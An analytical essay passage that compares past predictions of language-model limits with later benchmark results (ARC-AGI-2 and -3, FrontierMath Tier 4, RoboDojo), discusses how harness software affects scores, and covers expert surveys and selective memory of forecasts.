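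In August 2022, LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning made a much broader claim in *AI and the Limits of Language*. They wrote that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence", even if it trained until the heat death of the universe. This is explicitly a limit in principle. Nobody has refuted it, but it hasn't had a real test because the leading developers now also train their models on images.

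In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider about AGI* (May 2022), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus listed five things he predicted AI would not be able to do in 2029. One was to "work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen". That prediction has held so far.

In December 2022, three months before GPT-4 came out, Marcus published *What to expect when you're expecting … GPT-4*. He expected the model to share its predecessors' faults because it would work in much the same way, without an explicit model of the world. He wrote that "fluent hallucinations", meaning confident false statements, would "still be common", and OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report on GPT-4 that they were. He also predicted that developers would not be able to connect the model's output reliably to other programs. That was a fair description of GPT-4 at first, but today's agents depend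 on such connections.

The sixth forecast came from the staff of ARC Prize, which builds tests for AI. Before releasing ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, they expected that efficiency "would remain a dividing line between humans and AI", as they recall in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The test consists of small games with no instructions, so a player has to discover the controls, rules and goal by acting. The staff thought that an AI might finish a game but would need many more actions than a person. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize adds that brute-force programs still need many more.

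### The benchmark record

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, in March 2025. Language models without extended reasoning then scored 0%, and reasoning models scored in single digits. In December 2025 the best commercial model reached 37.6%, and a system that repeatedly refined a model's answers reached 54% (ARC Prize, 2025). By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had scored 95.8%.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 started even lower. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the highest launch score as 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and ARC Prize's revised paper put Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.50%. In May, GPT-5.5 still scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Then GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% on 9 July, Claude Opus 5 30.2% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra 62.7% in September.

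These percentages do not count games solved. On each level, the test compares the number of actions the AI took with a human baseline:

$$\text{level score} = \min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2\right)$$

An AI that finished every level but took three times as many actions as people would score only 11%. But at launch, ARC Prize planned to stop an AI once it had used five times the human number of actions, so any level it finished would earn at least 4%. Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% in total, so it finished at most an eighth of the levels, counting later levels more heavily as the scoring does. The early models mostly failed to work out the games at all, so slowness alone doesn't explain their low scores.

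FrontierMath Tier 4 tests research-level mathematics with problems that can take specialists weeks to solve but whose answers a program can check. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) gives the best score at the test's launch in July 2025 as about 5%, or two or three of the 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The two scores come from different versions of the test, because its publisher, Epoch AI, issued a corrected version with 43 problems in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some early answers that were marked wrong may therefore have been correct, but that could explain only part of the rise.

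| Benchmark | Best score near launch | Best later score | How the system changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Single digits, March 2025 | 95.8%, GPT-6.2, November 2026 | Newer reasoning models |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard software | 0.50%, Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 81.2%, Claude Fable 5.2, by December 2026 | Newer reasoning models |
| ARC-AGI-3, developer's memory software | No comparable score | 100%, GPT-6.2, November 2026 | Newer reasoning models that keep more of their earlier work |
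| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Newer reasoning models and a corrected set of problems |

The 81.2% comes from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, an account of the results that the foundation announced on 4 December.

A rising score can partly reflect practice for the test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on one game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks this fits a model that has trained on games of the same type, although his test cannot show what Anthropic did. ARC Prize attributed the ARC-AGI-3 gain to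 better logical reasoning. Both could have contributed, and neither would involve memorising the answers, since ARC Prize does not publish the games it uses for official scores.

### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. "Harness" is ARC Prize's term for the software around a model, which determines what the model can remember between moves.

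With the Standard harness, the model loses all its reasoning between moves except the notes it has chosen to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features of OpenAI's service to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. When the conversation gets too long, it condenses the older parts instead of cutting them off. The model's weights are the same with both harnesses.

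Letting Astra think for longer does not fully explain the difference. Developers can set how much reasoning a model does, and ARC Prize tested six settings.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

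TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better at the lowest setting with the adapter than at the highest setting without it. A plausible explanation is that a player who cannot remember an experiment's result has to repeat the experiment or guess, because thinking longer about the current screen cannot recover the result. More reasoning helped with the Standard harness, perhaps partly because it led to better notes.

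OpenAI had already made this argument about an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that Sol did much better when it kept its reasoning and condensed old material. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the new score, 38.3%, with the official 7.8%, which would be a fivefold increase. "Tripled" fits better with Sol's earlier score of 13.3% on the published practice games, so the gain is probably most fairly measured from that score.

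Software can also contribute knowledge of the game, which would make a high score less impressive. In a test with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness written for that game, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Chollet therefore objects to harnesses that contain knowledge about the benchmark but accepts general features that a developer offers to all its customers, a standard the Provider Adapter meets.

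*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in between. Their harness makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. They report 99% on the practice games with Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, without changing either model's weights. They ran Opus 4.8 first, then used the stronger Fable 5 to rerun any game that scored below 80, and kept the better score. ARC Prize has not verified the result.

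The network together with OpenAI's memory features passed, scoring above the human level. The network with only its own notes did not pass, although it got much further than any system had in the spring. The Standard harness is better for comparing one company's model with another's because every model gets the same software. For comparing a model with a person, I would give more weight to the adapter, because the human players could remember their earlier reasoning from move to move.

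### Which mechanism the results count against

Between Chollet's forecast in 2019 and o3's result in 2024, developers added reinforcement learning and long written reasoning, followed by tools and better memory. A critic can say that models trained only to predict text did hit a limit, at about 5% on the original ARC, and that a different kind of system then exceeded it. A defender can reply that the later models are still transformers that start with the same pre-training and write one token at a time. ARC Prize is closer to the critic. In 2025 it described reasoning systems as "a new technology we consider on par with the invention of LLMs".

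Both descriptions fit the facts, so the outcome of a forecast depends on what exactly it ruled out.

| Forecast | Mechanism it named | Test it named | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet, 2019 | Machine-learning techniques that existed in 2019 | ARC | Held for language models until developers added new techniques |
| LeCun, January 2022 | Training on text, at any scale | What happens to an object on a table | Failed |
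| Marcus, May 2022 | None | Cooking in an arbitrary kitchen in 2029 | Has held so far |
| Browning and LeCun, August 2022 | Training on language alone | None beyond "human intelligence" | Untested |
| Marcus, December 2022 | GPT-4 and the design it shared with earlier models | Frequent false statements | Held |
| ARC Prize, before March 2026 | None | Number of actions in unfamiliar games | Failed for GPT-6 Astra with the adapter |

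Only LeCun's table example and Marcus's claim about GPT-4 specify both a mechanism and a test precisely enough to leave little room for dispute. Chollet's forecast comes close, because the word "existing" limits it to the techniques of its day. The forecast did not rule out deep learning as part of a successful system, and people who cite o3 as a refutation overlook the word "existing".

The kitchen forecast has the opposite problem. If a robot cooks competently in strangers' kitchens in 2028, Marcus will have lost, but that alone won't show whether language models overcame a limit or a different design did what they could not.

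This ambiguity matters much less for the newer benchmarks. Leading models already used reinforcement learning and long written reasoning when ARC-AGI-2, FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3 appeared. On ARC-AGI-3, scores with the Standard harness rose from 0.50% to 81.2% in about nine months, and the models were still of the same broad type. Anyone who concluded from the March 2026 scores that such models could not learn unfamiliar games would have been wrong.

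How far pre-training alone could have gone remains unknown. To find out, researchers would have to test today's strongest models on the same puzzles before any post-training, but developers rarely release models at that stage. Astra's score with its reasoning set to "none" doesn't show this, because reinforcement learning had already changed the model's weights and it could still reason in its notes.

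As with Deep Blue, a program can succeed at a hard test without having broader abilities. In the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 competition, where programs had to run offline, Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model won with 91.25%, up from 24% for the previous year's winner. Faisal also reports that a model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, reached 35.7% on the public leaderboard. It has about one five-thousandth as many weights as the largest K2-Horizon model, and a system that small cannot know much about anything else. ARC Prize declined to call Astra generally intelligent because the games in its tests have fixed rules and definite goals, which most situations outside the games lack.

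### The physical world

LeCun's company AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence) raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 to develop world models as an alternative to language models. World models learn from video and other sensor data to predict what will happen next, including the results of a given action. A robot with a good world model could compare possible actions before trying any.

AMI's funding shows that investors take the idea seriously, but they have put far more money into language models. Even a great success for AMI would not establish a ceiling on its rivals, since two designs can reach the same level. Establishing one would require a physical task that AMI's systems learn and language models keep failing, despite a serious effort to train them for it.

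Until recently, the evidence from robotics favoured LeCun, because language models could pass law exams but were poor at controlling a pair of mechanical arms. RoboDojo is a benchmark in which an AI controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives scores of 27.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, and 64.9% for Fable 5.2, released in November. GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8%.

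According to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 can control robots on tasks it was not explicitly trained for, and that it beat most AI systems built specifically for robots. The company's video shows real robots solving a puzzle cube and unscrewing a bottle cap. Alex Albert of Anthropic concluded that "robotics will fall to the bitter lesson too", a reference to Sutton's essay.

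This is early evidence for a large claim, and it comes from the company that sells the model. A simulated robot does not have to deal with a greasy handle or a blunt knife, and a video can leave out failed attempts. Fable 5.2 also takes camera images as input, so its success does not contradict Browning and LeCun's claim about language alone. But it does count against the broader view that a model of this type cannot acquire physical skill because it learned mostly from text.

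PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. If that rate applies to each part, it fails on about 40 in every 1,000, which may be acceptable where a person or a second machine checks the result. Marcus's cook would face a harder job, because every kitchen has a different layout and a mistake could start a fire.

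### Reliability on long tasks

Reliability is a problem in computer tasks too. In one test, GPT-6.2 Astra had to find the right figures in real spreadsheets and reports to answer questions such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. According to OpenAI, it answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026).

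That figure could mean very different things. If every question were equally hard and the attempts independent, the success rate *p* on a single attempt would satisfy

$$p^5 = 0.625, \qquad p \approx 0.91$$

At the other extreme, the model could always get the same 62.5% of the questions right and the rest wrong. Running the model several times and taking the most common answer would remove most of the errors in the first case but none in the second, though in the second users could learn which questions to avoid. We can't tell from the score alone which case is closer to the truth, or whether the remaining errors are easy to fix.

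Scores on longer work are also well short of perfect. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, the best score Hindustan Times reports is 53.9%, for Gemini 4 Carbon. But Anthropic describes an experiment in which Fable 5.2 started from an empty folder and built an operating system that runs on a laptop, with windows, a login screen and drivers for the disk and keyboard. The work took eight days and more than 1,000 subagents, which are copies of a model that each handle part of a job.

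The operating system is evidence against LeCun's simple formula for compounding errors, although software is a favourable case because agents can test it as they go. One successful project also does not show how often such projects fail or how easy the failures are to notice, and someone deciding whether to trust a model with a week's work needs to know both.

### Creative leaps in science

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, who also led the work on Penrose's chess puzzle, makes a narrower case for a limit in *LLMs Can't Jump* (2026). He draws on Einstein's account of how physicists arrive at theories. In that account, physicists use logic to derive testable predictions from a theory's axioms, but they can't derive the axioms logically from experience and have to jump to them. Zahavy argues that language models are increasingly good at the logical part but lack what Einstein used to make the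 jump.

Solving famous open problems does not refute Zahavy's claim. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a decades-old question about networks. If the proof is right, the model did something original that no mathematician had managed. But that would be much better evidence against the claim that language models only repeat their training data than against Zahavy's claim, because people had already stated the problem and agreed on the axioms.

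Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a test that comes closer. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in about 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A success would be very hard to dismiss, provided that the training data contained no later physics. A failure would be less informative, because the model might fail for lack of data, since far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on.

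It is also unclear how much such a limit would matter for general intelligence. Very few physicists have ever made a jump like Einstein's, and nobody concludes that the others lack general intelligence. But the limit would matter a great deal to anyone who expects AI to transform fundamental science. ARC Prize's next test, ARC-AGI-4, may provide some evidence on a smaller scale. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release it in early 2027 and to focus on tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones.

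### What experts expect

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, mostly researchers, for its March 2025 report on the future of the field. Seventy-six percent of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence.

Respondents with different views could all answer "unlikely", though people often cite this result as a verdict against language models. Someone who believes that transformers have a ceiling would give that answer, and so would someone who expects transformers to succeed after a few new ideas, such as lasting memory. The respondents also had to decide for themselves whether "current approaches" included the reinforcement learning behind o1, which OpenAI had released only in September 2024. The survey therefore measures doubt about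 continuing as before, and it predates nearly all the results described here.

More recent opinion is less sceptical but harder to summarise. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing, November 2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" a general intelligence, by which he means an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. This definition excludes physical work and most dealings with other people. In one test, he asked the model to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year. It considered 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for equipment sales representatives, and read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to write the first issues. It is unclear whether anyone will pay for the newsletter. Mollick still finds areas where the model does much worse than people, but he says that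 these weaknesses are no longer simple errors and have become harder to describe.

This is one experienced user's judgement, not a survey. Its definition of general intelligence also excludes the physical skills where LeCun expects language models to fail, so the two men could agree on every fact and still disagree about how close it is.

### The predictions people remember

Six forecasts are far too few to give a success rate, and the ones people remember can't provide a fair sample. If a critic says a machine will never do something and it does it a year later, people quote the forecast for years, but if the machine still cannot do it, nothing reminds anyone of the forecast. Marcus's correct prediction about GPT-4's hallucinations is therefore much less famous than LeCun's wrong one about the table.

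Optimists also benefit when people forget past predictions. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would do better than them within five years. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones. A critic who said in 2016 that reading scans was only part of the job, and that software trained on labelled images would not do the rest, made a sound prediction, but hardly anyone quotes it.

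The choice of benchmarks also distorts the record. ARC Prize designs each new test around what current models do badly, so a launch score near zero partly reflects the choice of tasks. Developers then work on those weaknesses. A steep rise on such a test shows that the weakness was not permanent, but it exaggerates how fast models are improving at everything else. Tasks that are hard to measure, such as running a kitchen or managing people over several years, rarely become benchmarks, so a persistent failure at them would not appear in benchmark results.

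Whether a forecast comes true can depend on how the test is run. In July 2026, when the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 7.8%, Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that if the charted trend continued, models would saturate the test by the end of the year. With the Provider Adapter, they did so within two months, but with the Standard harness, the best score in December was still 81.2%.
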